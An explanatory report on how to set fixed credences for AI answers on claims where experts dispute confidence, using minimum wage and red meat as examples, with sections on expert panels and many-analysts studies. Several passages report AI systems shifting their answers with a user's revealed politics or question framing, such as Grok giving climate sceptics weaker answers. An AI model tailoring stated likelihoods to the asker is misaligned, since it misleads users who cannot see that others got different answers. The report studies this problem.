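# Setting the reference credence for AI answers when experts dispute how confident to be

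## What a reference credence is and why disputed expert confidence makes it hard to set

A credence is how likely someone takes a claim to be true, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A reference credence is the credence, or range of credences, that an AI system's answers on a claim must express, no matter who asks or how the answer is framed. When experts agree, as they do that smoking causes lung cancer, setting one is easy and needs no procedure. It is harder when experts disagree about what the evidence shows, and harder still when they also disagree about how strong that evidence is.

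### Three summaries of one literature

Economists summarize the research on US minimum wages in three incompatible ways, which Neumark and Shirley (2021) list at the start of their review, *Myth or Measurement*. Some say it is now well established that higher minimum wages do not reduce employment. Others say the evidence is very mixed, with effects centred on zero, and supports no strong conclusion. Still others say most of the evidence points to job loss.

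Serious economists support each account. Michael Reich told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2019 that the best studies indicate minimal to no harm to employment from a $15 minimum wage. Scores of economists, including the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton and Peter Diamond, signed a letter that year stating that the weight of the evidence showed little or no job loss from modest increases in the minimum wage. David Card and Alan Krueger, whose 1995 book helped reopen the question, wrote in 2015 that later studies were about as likely to find job gains as job losses. Michael Strain judged in 2019 that the weight of the evidence favoured job losses too large to neglect.

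Neumark and Shirley do not find it odd that studies differ, but they were surprised that economists who had read the same papers could not agree on a summary. They are parties to the dispute, since at least one of them worked on 11 of the 70 papers they reviewed and their count favours job loss. Still, the three summaries are on the record whatever one thinks of their conclusion. The dispute has continued since then. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, summarised the literature again and found a "fairly modest" effect on jobs. In June 2026, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined the research designs behind two prominent papers that report very limited effects, if any.

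Experts can disagree about whether a claim is true (a dispute about conclusions) or about how strongly the existing evidence supports it (a dispute about confidence). Neumark (2023), in *What Can We Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment?*, similarly distinguishes conflict over the best method for detecting job losses from conflict over what the literature as a whole shows.

A 2016 paper by Liu and colleagues reports considerable support for the prediction that minimum wages lower employment, then adds that a few studies find zero or even positive effects. Neumark's 2023 slides list that passage under summaries that point to job loss, but an undated set of his slides with the same title lists it under "no clear evidence". If one expert can read the same passage as expressing two levels of confidence, a program that tries to extract a credence from experts' prose will struggle.

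### Why reporting what the experts think is not enough

The economic example throughout this report is the claim that a moderate rise in a US state's minimum wage lowers employment among the workers whose pay it raises (the "jobs claim"). The standard advice to an AI system or a journalist facing such a question is to report what the experts think.

This mostly works when experts dispute conclusions. Suppose that 70 of 100 economists believed the jobs claim, 30 did not, and all 100 thought the evidence decent but short of decisive. An answer could report the split and the shared view of the evidence, and all 100 would accept it as an accurate account of their views. Someone would still have to choose a rule for turning a 70–30 split into a credence, but the economists would agree on the inputs.

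Now suppose the economists disagree about how strong the evidence is. "The evidence is mixed" is one of the three rival summaries, though it sounds neutral, and economists in the other two camps think it is false. "Economists disagree" is true, but readers will probably take it to mean something like even odds, which is the middle summary again. The reporter wanted to take a confidence level from the experts, but they disagree about what it should be.

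The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds, positive above them and negative below. The weight of a piece of evidence is the change it causes in the log-odds, logit(credence after) − logit(credence before). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this measure to track how each added study moves a language model's forecast. Suppose three economists all start at 0.5 on the jobs claim and read the same papers. One gives the literature a weight of +2 and ends at 0.88, another gives it 0 and stays at 0.50, and the third gives it −2 and ends at 0.12. These figures are invented but correspond roughly to the three summaries. The economists' credences differ only because they weigh the literature differently. Averaging the three credences is the obvious compromise, but it gives 0.50, which is one of the disputed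 positions.

The second running example comes closer to a pure dispute about confidence. The meat claim is that eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week lowers an adult's risk of early death. In 2019 the research group NutriRECS published a set of reviews in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and advised adults to keep eating meat as before. According to the journal's statement, quoted in The Cancer Letter, studies that followed millions of people found a very small reduction in risk among those who ate three fewer servings of red or processed meat a week, but the association was "very uncertain".

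Other researchers objected immediately, though few disputed the numbers. Tim Key, an Oxford epidemiologist, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new papers looking at red and processed meat consumption*, a collection of comments for journalists, that the results were "essentially identical" to the existing evidence and that only the description had changed. He gave the example of processed meat and bowel cancer. The new estimate was a 19% greater risk for every 50 grams eaten a day, compared with the 18% that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had cited in 2015. Susan Jebb, also at Oxford, agreed that the evidence was weak but rejected the conclusion. Part of this dispute is over whether a small benefit is worth giving up meat for, which can't be settled by setting a credence, but part of it is about how to grade evidence.

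### Credence, certainty of evidence and calibration

The 2019 reviews used GRADE, a widely used set of criteria that rates the certainty of a body of evidence, down to "very low". The rating measures how far one can trust the studies, not how likely the claim is. Kevin McConway, a statistician, wrote in the same collection of comments that the pooled numbers take each study's results at face value, while the GRADE rating concerns how likely the studies are to suffer from bias. The meat claim could easily have a low rating and still be likely. David Nunan of Oxford thought the reviews were sound and the underlying science weak, but he still observed that the uncertain differences tended to favour less meat.

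According to the Harvard Chan School's *Evaluating the evidence for limiting red meat consumption*, critics at Harvard argued that the grading scheme, GRADE, was mainly a tool for judging drug trials and did not suit nutrition research, where long randomised trials are rarely feasible. Their paper, by Qian, Riddle and colleagues (2020), is titled *Red and Processed Meats and Health Risks: How Strong Is the Evidence?* A low grade can therefore be part of the dispute about confidence, and an AI system that copies the grade has taken a side.

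A claim can be very likely even when the studies of it get a low grade as evidence. Suppose the only study of whether stiff new boots cause blisters on a long walk is a questionnaire that thirty hikers filled in at a car park. Any scheme would rate that evidence very low, yet most people would put the claim at 0.9 before seeing the questionnaire, because they know about friction and have owned boots. If the study deserves a weight of +0.2, it raises the credence from 0.90 to 0.92. Strong evidence can also leave a credence at 0.5, as when ten thousand tosses give excellent evidence about a fair coin but the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads.

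Researchers who build tests for language models have also had to separate evidence strength from truth. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), which covers 22 models, labels each clinical claim for its evidence grade and, independently, for its truth. For example, a service that the US Preventive Services Task Force grades C gets a low evidence grade and the label "true". The study describes such mismatches as rare, which is presumably why confusing grade with truth seldom causes problems.

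Calibration is the match between stated credences and how often claims given those credences prove true. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is the closest thing there is to an objective check on credences, but it is less helpful here because nobody can simply observe whether the jobs claim was true, as they can with rain. Checking calibration can improve how a system sets credences across many claims that do get settled, but a system that gives the jobs claim a credence of 0.88 and one that gives it 0.50 could both have excellent calibration records.

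*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for applying the idea of credence to software. It fits models' choices under many framings and concludes that one can usefully describe even weaker models as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities, and though a model's behavior need not follow from the probability it states. A reference credence does not depend on whether models have degrees of belief, since it constrains what their answers express.

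### What may vary in an answer and what may not

An AI system can reasonably change its tone, emphasis, and order of points for different people, but the likelihood its answer conveys must stay the same.

Suppose the reference credence for the jobs claim is 0.7 (again an invented figure). A café owner asks about a coming minimum wage rise. The answer opens with staffing, says there is about a 70% chance that a rise like this one eliminates some low-paid jobs in the state, and explains what to look at in the payroll. A kitchen porter asks the same thing. That answer opens with pay, says that hourly wages at the bottom will go up, and adds that there is also about a 70% chance that some low-paid jobs go. It is fine for the two answers to lead with different effects. But if the porter's answer said "some economists worry that" instead of "about a 70% chance that", it would be just as polite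 and just as true, yet the porter would come away with a much lower estimate than the owner.

Stating a probability does not make an answer safe either, because its wording can affect how it is read. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decision scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. They gave each to seven language models at several probabilities, worded as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as the matching loss (a 40% chance of not getting it), and the models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Flips between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%, and nearly all the changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". Because the framing was in the question, the study tested how models read probabilities, not how they write them. Still, the wording affected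 the confidence models expressed, which a reference credence is meant to protect. In a smaller follow-up, first rewriting the probabilities into one standard form cut the rate of change from about 34% to under 7%, so at least some of the problem looks fixable.

### Why an AI system needs a settled figure more than a human adviser does

Human advisers manage without reference credences. An economist who leans towards 0.8 on the jobs claim tells her students and a few reporters, and a colleague who leans towards 0.3 tells his. Their errors partly cancel, and anyone interested can ask both. A model repeats the same lean in every conversation, and OpenAI and Google each have more than 900 million monthly users, according to company figures cited in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026).

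Scale matters more because users can't see when a model treats them differently from others. A person who gets a hedged answer can't tell from their own conversation that someone else got a firm one. And models do shift with the person. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, swapped only the politically loaded terms in a question (such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants") and found that the side a model supported reversed in 16.9% of matched pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Most of the questions were about policy, where a model can change sides without changing any factual claim, but the same habit applied to a factual claim would change the likelihood the model gives it.

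We can call such a shift slant only if we have something to measure it against. Timoneda's audit ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, varied the political identity that the user revealed, and fixed the target answers in advance. For climate change the target was 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, taken from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Four systems gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers within 0.2 points of each other, close to the target. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, 8.35 with strong believers and 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing. Comparing users shows that Grok's answers shifted, but the target is needed to show that the sceptics got the worse answer. If every user had received a 6.78, the comparison would have shown no problem. On abortion, where no answer is correct, Timoneda could set only a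 neutral band from 4 to 6. The jobs claim falls between these cases because it has a true answer, but no panel has supplied a figure that all camps accept.

If a reference credence is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong number, and the useful variety among human advisers disappears. Publishing a range reduces this problem, and critics can find and challenge a published error, which is hard to do with a lean that differs from chat to chat. For value-laden questions, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) also prefers one source that all camps trust to several that rival camps trust separately, though it grants that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. It adds that the task is harder in practice for an AI system than for Wikipedia, whose editors decide which views count as fringe only for the articles they have, because an AI system has to respond to whatever anyone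 asks.

### Where the figure could come from

A reference credence could come from four sources. A consensus statement is a text that a panel of experts has agreed on, usually for an official or professional body. A meta-analysis uses a statistical formula to combine the numerical results of many studies into one estimate. An expert survey puts the same question to many experts separately and reports the spread of their answers. The model's own reading of the evidence is the probability that the AI system assigns to a claim after processing the studies.

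The claim has to be worded precisely before any of these sources is much use, since "lowers employment" covers the loss of one job in a thousand and of one in ten, and experts who seem to disagree may have different sizes in mind. The next steps are to find what each source yields for the jobs claim and the meat claim, and then to combine sources that conflict. The system's answers must then reflect the resulting figure, which calls for tests across users and framings. The last question is who may choose the source: the developer that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it, or the user who talks to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for political answers, but as Timoneda points out, neither company's document covers how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

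## Stating the claim precisely and finding out what the experts disagree about

The questions people ask an AI system are rarely precise enough to assign a credence to. "Will a higher minimum wage hurt workers?" mixes a prediction with a judgement about what counts as hurt, and it doesn't specify which workers, how much higher, or compared with what. So the procedure starts by rewriting the question as a claim that can be given a credence. The next step is to ask why the experts' credences still differ, since the rewriting removes some of the differences.

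### Turning a question into a claim

A usable claim specifies the population, the size of the change, the outcome, the period over which the outcome is measured, and the comparison. It also makes clear whether the number refers to the average effect of such changes or the effect in a place where nobody has tried one yet.

Value judgements are removed at this stage, and only predictions get reference credences. "Should the state raise its minimum wage?" depends on predictions about jobs, pay and prices, and also on how one weighs a lost job against other people's pay rises. "Is it worth eating less steak?" also combines predictions with a value judgement. Words like "modest", "safe" and "serious" need care because they add a judgement about what matters to something that looks like a prediction.

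For the two running claims, the result looks like this:

| Detail | Jobs claim | Meat claim |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All workers in a US state whose pay the rise lifts, whatever their age or industry | Adults under 65 who now eat at least three servings of unprocessed red meat a week |
| Change | A rise of 10–25% in the state's minimum wage | Three fewer servings a week, of about 100 grams each, kept up |
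| Outcome | How many of these workers have a job | Death from any cause |
| Period | The three years after the rise | The next ten years |
| Comparison | The same state in the same years without the rise | The same adults eating as before |
| Average or new place | Average over such rises in US states | Average over such adults |
| Weak version | Own-wage elasticity below 0 | Any reduction in the risk |
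| Strong version | Own-wage elasticity below −0.4 | A reduction of at least 5% |

Several of these entries (the 10–25% range, the three years, the 5%) are simply choices, and others would serve as well.

The meat claim doesn't cover someone who eats one serving a week, since she can't eat three fewer. The effect of giving up steak also depends on what people eat instead, and lentils may do them more good than white bread. The claim in the table covers whatever people ordinarily eat instead, so a claim about swapping steak for lentils would need its own credence. The word "lowers" is causal, meaning that the same people would be less likely to die if they changed their diet. This is a bigger claim than that people who eat less meat live longer, since those people may also smoke less. A 5% reduction means five fewer deaths per 1,000 adults in a group where 100 would have died, but only one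 fewer per 2,000 in a group where 10 in 1,000 would have died. The age limit in the first row therefore affects how much the answer matters to the person asking.

### Why the jobs claim has a weak and a strong version

The own-wage elasticity of a minimum-wage rise is the percentage change it causes in a group's employment divided by the percentage change it causes in the group's average wage. Dube and Zipperer show why the division matters with two invented cases. In the first, the rise affects half of all restaurant workers, and each 1% increase in the minimum wage cuts restaurant jobs by 0.10%. In the second, it affects a tenth of retail workers, and each 1% increase cuts retail jobs by 0.02%. Restaurants lose jobs at five times the rate, but their average pay also rises five times as much, so the own-wage elasticity is −0.20 in both cases. Zipperer adds in the *Journal of Law and Political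 Economy* that a 10% rise in the minimum lifts average pay by less than 10% even among affected workers, because those who already earned slightly more than the old minimum get a smaller rise.

The weak version of the jobs claim says that the elasticity is below zero, meaning that some jobs are lost. The strong version uses the same −0.4 cut-off as Dube and Zipperer, who call an effect at most small if the elasticity is less negative than −0.4, medium between −0.4 and −0.8, and large beyond that. If hours don't change, the total earnings of the affected group change by roughly the percentage rise in wages multiplied by (1 + elasticity). At −0.4, job losses cancel 40% of the gain in earnings, and at −1 they cancel all of it. Unlike zero and −1, −0.4 isn't a natural place to draw a line, and Dube and Zipperer acknowledge that such categories are partly subjective.

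Separating the two versions can show that experts who seem to disagree hold the same view. Suppose two economists both have a best guess of −0.2 for the elasticity, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both then have a credence of 0.84 in the weak version and 0.16 in the strong one. One tells a reporter that minimum wages reduce employment, the other says that fears of big job losses are overblown, and the reporter writes up a controversy. Vague claims do harm mainly by making experts seem further apart than they are.

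The last choice, between the average effect and the effect in a new place, also changes the credence. Effects vary between places, groups and periods by more than sampling error explains (this is called heterogeneity). Suppose the same two economists think that effects in individual states vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their total uncertainty about the effect in the next state to raise its minimum wage is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. Their credence in the weak version falls to 0.71 and their credence in the strong version rises to 0.29, although they have learned nothing new. A café owner who asks about a coming rise in her own state needs these single-state credences, but most published summaries of the research report the average effect.

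### Sorting what is left by its cause

Even after the claim is stated precisely, experts may disagree about how confident to be for several reasons. They may still be assessing different claims, accepting different studies as evidence, using different methods, or meaning different things by "confident". They may also start from different prior credences or have interests at stake. These causes often occur together, but they need to be handled differently.

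When experts quote different quantities, it is a sign that they are assessing different claims. Dube and Zipperer criticize Neumark and Shirley's review for mixing quantities in a chart that shows −0.14 for one study and −0.07 for another. The −0.14 is an own-wage elasticity, and a small one, while the −0.07 is the response of total employment to the minimum wage itself. Since few workers earn the minimum, −0.07 implies very large job losses among those who do, yet a reader of the chart would conclude that the first study found twice the job loss. A dispute of this kind is no reason to widen the reference credence. Instead, each claim should get its own credence.

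Experts who include different studies will agree about what each study found but disagree about the overall result. Among US studies in academic journals, 28% of those in Neumark and Shirley's data show a job gain, compared with 41% in Dube and Zipperer's collection. The two collections share 36 studies and record the same direction of effect for 33 of them, so nearly all of the gap comes from studies that appear in only one collection. Dube and Zipperer lack 33 studies that Neumark and Shirley include, 31 of them because the studies had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. Only 15% of the 33 found job gains. Neumark and Shirley lack 20 studies that Dube and Zipperer include, 12 of which came out in 2021 or later. Half of the 20 found gains.

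The admission rule has a decent defence, because it is hard to attribute a change in jobs to the minimum wage if a study can't show that the minimum wage raised anyone's pay. *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025), the updated collection of 97 studies, still requires a statistically significant wage effect. But most of the studies the rule removes found job losses. Calculating the reference credence under each rule shows how much the choice of rule matters. If the two results barely differ, the dispute over admission can be ignored. If they differ a lot, either someone has to defend one rule on its merits or the reference credence has to be a range that covers both results.

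Experts disagree about method when the same data give different answers under different assumptions. Economists often estimate how raising the minimum wage affects teenagers by assuming that teen employment in states that raised it would otherwise have moved in parallel with teen employment in other states. Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016) argue in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, a reply to criticism from Neumark, Salas and Wascher, that the job losses this model suggests mostly reflect trends that began before the increases. When they used a statistical procedure to choose the corrections for state trends, the employment elasticity was −0.01, or practically zero.

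Reading the papers won't reveal every such dispute. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers ten published papers and finds that many of the choices that most affect the results get little or no discussion. One of the papers reports that its results didn't change when observations were grouped differently to calculate the uncertainty, but under that grouping every headline result lost statistical significance.

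### What happens when many analysts get the same data

Several experiments have given many analysts the same data and the same question to test whether disputes over method are really about something else, such as politics or incompetence.

The best known study of this kind is *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, by Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018). They asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams analysed the data, read each other's methods without seeing the results, and could then revise their own analyses. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically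 significant bias against dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and their colleagues' ratings of the work did not explain the spread in estimates.

The estimates disagree less than their range suggests. The two highest come from teams with very large margins of error (one interval runs from 0.11 to 78.66), and without them the top of the range is 1.71. Some of the remaining disagreement may again come from a vague question. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" can ask for a plain comparison of rates, or for a comparison between players who are alike in position, size and so on. The three teams that used no control variables beyond the number of games got 1.38, 1.39 and 1.71, while the six that used six or seven got between 1.12 and 1.34. These are only nine teams, and they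 differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if some of them were answering a different question.

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) reports an experiment that can separate disagreement caused by a vague question from disagreement caused by method. In it, 146 research teams estimated the effect of DACA, a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children, on eligible people's chance of working full-time. Each team did the task three times. In the first round the teams could choose almost everything. In the second the organisers specified which people to compare, and in the third they also supplied cleaned data. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

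The increase in the second round came largely from teams that didn't follow the instructions. The drop in the third round was not a statistically significant reduction in the variance of the estimates, though sample sizes, which had varied hugely, became nearly identical. Randomly assigned peer review had no effect, and neither did the researchers' background or experience. So a precise question does not guarantee agreement, and a lot depends on routine data-cleaning decisions that nobody debates in public.

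Studies in other fields have found similar results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Auer and colleagues (2022) coordinated 161 researchers in 73 teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that the teams' estimates on a question about immigration policy varied substantially. It also lists a 2020 brain-imaging experiment by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues as one in which independent teams reached conflicting conclusions.

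Each of these organisers picked their own question, and may have picked one that invites disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, avoids that problem by sampling 100 published studies and having at least five analysts retest one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Agreement was higher for experiments (82%) than for observational studies (69%), the kind both running claims mostly depend on.

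The 2% figure matters most for setting a reference credence. Competent analysts with the same data seldom reach opposite conclusions. No team in the football experiment found a significant bias in the other direction either. But analysts often disagree about whether there is enough evidence to conclude anything, so differences of method tend to produce disputes about confidence, even among people with no stake in the answer.

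If there is a good test of which method is right, such as checking whether a trend began before the policy did, the reference credence should follow the better method. Otherwise, the spread between methods counts as extra uncertainty. Suppose a study puts the elasticity at −0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. A reader with no prior leaning should then give the weak version of the jobs claim a credence of about 0.98. If estimates from equally competent teams would vary around that one with a standard deviation of 0.15, the total standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.15²), or about 0.18, and the credence drops to about 0.87. Adding more studies reduces this extra uncertainty only if they make different choices, because averaging studies that share a bad assumption preserves the error.

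### Different meanings of "confident", different priors and interests

Two experts can agree on a number and describe it with different adjectives. Much of the quarrel over the 2019 meat reviews looks like this, since critics such as Tim Key accepted the numbers but objected to the description. Confidence in a claim also differs from confidence in the method used to test it, and the football experiment measured the two separately. Team leaders rated how likely it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, while analysts rated how confident they were that another team's approach suited the question. An analyst could think the bias very likely and the approach poor without contradicting herself.

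Statistical significance gives "confidence" another meaning. One team analyzing football data reported an odds ratio of 1.28 with an interval from 1.04 to 1.57, and another reported 1.12 with an interval from 0.88 to 1.43. By the usual convention, only the first "found an effect", though the two results are quite compatible. The remedy is to ask each expert directly how likely the claim is, and never to infer a number from a phrase such as "low confidence in the evidence", which doesn't mean a probability of 0.5.

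Differences in priors are easy to miss because an expert's final credence doesn't show where she started. Much of the difference on the jobs claim comes from theory. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) sets out the standard competitive model, in which the own-wage elasticity is −(1 − s)σ − sη, where s is labour's share of production, σ measures how easily firms replace workers with machines, and η measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. All three are positive, so the model always predicts job losses. With invented values of s = 0.3, σ = 0.3 and η = 1, the elasticity is −0.51, and an economist who trusts the model would lean towards even the strong version of the claim before reading any studies. But if employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum wage need not reduce employment and may increase it. An economist who thinks most low-wage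 employers have that power starts with a much lower credence.

Economists who weigh the literature the same way can still disagree because they started at different credences, which is the reverse of the case in Section 1. Suppose two economists both give the literature a weight of +1 in log-odds. The one who started at 0.8 ends at 0.92, and the one who started at 0.3 ends at 0.54. A sign of this kind of dispute is that experts agree about how much each study should move a reader but disagree about the final credence. The reference credence should then be given with its starting point, or as a range that covers the reasonable starting points. Experts will also need to debate the evidence behind their priors, such as how much power low-wage employers have, and they should not count that evidence again when weighing the studies.

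The remaining thing to check is the experts' interests. The Cato Institute, a think tank with its own position on the minimum wage, traced figures in the American press to two advocacy organisations, the National Employment Law Project and the Economic Policy Institute, and from there to a line of papers that challenge the traditional view. Arindrajit Dube is an author of all four papers it names as key. An affiliation alone is weak evidence of bias, since nearly everyone in this dispute has one. The evidence is stronger when an expert's separate choices (which workers to count, which studies to admit, how to handle state trends) all push the answer the same way. Evidence on how much researchers' politics affect their findings is mixed. Huntington-Klein and Portner cite work that found an effect, but also note that in some many-analysts studies the researchers' characteristics explained only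 a small share of the variation in results.

An expert's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim less likely to be true, so it shouldn't shift the reference credence directly. It is a reason to redo the expert's choices independently, and to treat several papers by overlapping teams as weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers. It also makes agreement between rivals stronger evidence. The 33 matching verdicts out of 36 count for more because the two pairs of authors would have preferred different totals.

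### Wording that gives the wanted answer

A precise claim is also easier to rig than a vague one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* is an accurate headline, given that "little" covers every elasticity between 0 and −0.4. About two-thirds of the 36 studies in both reviews found a negative effect, so "most minimum wage studies have found job losses" would be accurate too. Someone could get a low credence by using the strong version of the claim and counting all low-wage workers, or a high one by using the weak version and counting only teenagers, for whom the estimates are somewhat more negative. Each choice would be defensible, and the two credences might differ by 0.7 or more.

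The best protection is to fix the wording before anyone looks at the estimates, and to have people from both camps approve it before they know which side it favors. The wording should also match what users ask. Few of them want to know about teenagers in restaurants, even though many studies cover that group. Where two versions are both reasonable, as with the weak and strong versions of the jobs claim, each should get a reference credence. The strong version's credence can't be higher than the weak version's, because any elasticity below −0.4 is also below zero.

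## Consensus statements as the source

An expert consensus statement is the first place to look for a reference credence. Climate scientists, cancer researchers and nutrition panels publish such statements, and an AI system that relies on one can tell a sceptical user which experts support the answer. But panels seldom publish a probability. They write "high confidence", "low certainty" or "probably carcinogenic", and each phrase belongs to a scale with its own rules. Converting the phrase into a credence requires knowing the scale and how the panel chose its wording.

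### How a panel settles on its wording

The people who choose a panel's members also determine its range of prior opinion. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, the elected Bureau chooses the authors, according to a draft session report (IPCC, 2026). NutriRECS, the group behind the 2019 advice on meat, drew up a list of people without apparent vested interests, asked them about financial and intellectual conflicts over the previous three years, and turned one person away, according to Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues in *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*. Such a screen keeps out partisans, but it can also keep out researchers who have taken a position because they know the studies well.

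The rules of an evidence review can limit its final confidence before anyone reads a study. NutriRECS set its main question in a 2018 protocol, *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*. The panel later chose to ask about eating three fewer servings a week, because people in North America and Western Europe eat two to four on average. That choice is reasonable, but it partly determines how big the effect looks, and the panel later called the effect "very small".

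The members then talk and draft. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to the figures in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. NutriRECS similarly had each panellist fill in a form on the evidence before the final meeting.

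The wording of a consensus statement also depends on the panel's approval rule. Suppose ten members of a 14-member panel have a credence of 0.9 in a claim and four have 0.6. If all 14 must accept the wording, the panel can't call the claim "likely" (at least 0.66), so it publishes something weaker. If a majority decides, the panel can publish "very likely" (at least 0.9), but readers won't learn about the other four unless the panel reports the count. Neither statement conveys the members' average credence of 0.81. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so those summaries risk being worded too weakly. Discussion can make panel members overconfident while a consensus requirement makes the text express less confidence than most of them have, and a reader who sees only the text can't tell which effect was larger.

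### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC's rules are the most explicit attempt by any large panel to standardise this kind of language. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask each chapter team to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then to rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding on a three-by-three grid, where confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. The team then chooses one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". The grid only guides this choice, so two teams could give the same ratings and choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only the two ratings.

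The second scale is for findings whose uncertainty the authors can put into numbers, using statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. They call it likelihood, and each term on it has a published meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
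| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Only the likelihood scale yields a credence. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". In its 2013 report, the IPCC estimated climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It judged a value above 6 °C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. The credence for such a value is therefore between 0 and 0.1, and "medium confidence" describes the research behind that range. A program that converted "medium confidence" to a credence of 0.5 would overstate the chance at least fivefold.

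The likelihood terms are especially useful because authors are supposed to use them only where their confidence is high or very high, unless they state a lower level. A "likely" with no stated confidence level therefore implies that they judged the evidence to be good. They must also not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. This rules out turning "we can't tell" into even odds, which causes so much trouble with the jobs claim.

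The terms stand for probability ranges that overlap. "Likely" covers everything from 0.66 to 1, so a system should keep that range rather than convert it to a made-up number such as 0.83. Authors sometimes choose a wider range so that they can state it with more confidence, for instance by calling an outcome "unlikely" with high confidence rather than "very unlikely" with medium confidence. This is one of the few ways a panel can handle a dispute about confidence without hiding it, because more experts can honestly agree to a wider range.

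Unfortunately the IPCC relies heavily on the other scale, confidence. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the working group on physical science mostly used likelihood in the fourth assessment, while the group on cutting emissions used only ratings of evidence and agreement. The 2010 rules were meant to bring the groups' approaches together. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, examined three later special reports and found that authors' use of confidence terms had continued to grow. He also notes critics' complaints that earlier authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the scales remain hard to tell apart. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from the sixth assessment for *CLIMATEX*, a dataset for testing language models. A commentator in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complained that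 such a label at the end of a general statement means little more than "we think that".

Lacombe and colleagues left out the "very low confidence" level because it hardly ever appeared in final texts. Mastrandrea and colleagues had told authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern. The published statements are therefore filtered, and a claim's absence from them is not evidence that it is improbable.

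Under these rules, the jobs claim would clearly get a low agreement rating. The evidence rating is harder to set because it depends partly on whether the studies are consistent, which is what economists are arguing about. Neumark would probably call the evidence "robust" and others "medium". When evidence is robust but agreement is low, authors may assign a confidence level "when possible" and otherwise report only the two ratings. Those ratings would be an honest description, but they don't include a credence. The grid can record disagreement about the finding but not about the strength of the evidence, because the authors must settle that among themselves before they fill in the evidence rating.

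### GRADE and its ceiling on observational studies

Medical panels mostly use GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, such as those that follow people who chose their own diets, starts at low. People who eat little meat may also drink less, exercise more or see a doctor sooner, and statistical adjustment removes only the effects of what researchers measured well. The bias that remains is called residual confounding. Enlarging a study doesn't reduce it, which is the best argument for the low starting level.

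Reviewers can then lower the grade for risk of bias, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, indirect evidence or signs that studies with unwelcome results went unpublished. They can raise the grade of observational evidence for three reasons, which Qian and colleagues list in a table. A large effect can raise it one level if the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. The grade can also rise if more exposure goes with more harm (a dose-response gradient), or if any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

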